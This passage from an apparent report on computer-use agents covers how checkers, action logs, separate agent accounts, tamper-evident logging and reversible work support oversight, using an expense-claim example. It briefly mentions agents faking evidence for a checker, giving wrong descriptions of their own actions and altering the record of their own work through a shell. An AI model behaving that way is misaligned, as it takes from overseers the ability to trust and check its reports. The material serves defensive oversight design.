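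A checker can also read the agent's action record, as the WeaveBench judge by Li and colleagues does. Reading the record helps the checker detect faked evidence but exposes it to the agent's own explanations, which StateAct is designed to avoid.

### Logs and undo

If the finance department questions the claim a month later, the employee needs to know what the agent did. Google advises developers to log the prompts, the screenshots, the actions the model proposed, the safety decisions and the actions the software carried out. Newer Gemini models also describe the intent of each action, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." These descriptions make a log easier to read, but the model writes them and they could be wrong, so a reviewer still needs the record of the click itself.

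Claude in Chrome keeps a history of the permissions a user has granted. Anthropic says companies on its team and enterprise plans can also send records of Cowork activity to their own monitoring software. Screenshots in such records can contain private information. Anthropic tells these customers that its automated browser checks can access the latest screenshot and that it can keep a copy.

A log should also show whether the agent or the person took each action. OpenAI warns that websites may treat Codex's clicks as coming from the user's account, so the expense site's records would probably show only that the employee submitted the claim. Giving each agent a separate Windows account solves this on the computer itself. Microsoft (2025) announced a preview in which administrators can use those accounts and the event logs to observe what agents do. Microsoft also lists a tamper-evident log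 among its principles. Without one, an agent with a shell might be able to alter the record of its own work unnoticed.

Mistakes are easiest to undo if the agent works reversibly from the start. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, the recycle bin and dry runs, which show what a command would do without doing it. These precautions matter more for scripts than for clicks, because scripts often bypass the recycle bin. Restoring a virtual machine to a saved snapshot goes further, and WeaveBench does this after every task.

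A snapshot restores only the machine. It would bring back deleted receipts, but the submitted claim would still be in the company's system, and the employee would have to ask the finance department to withdraw it.
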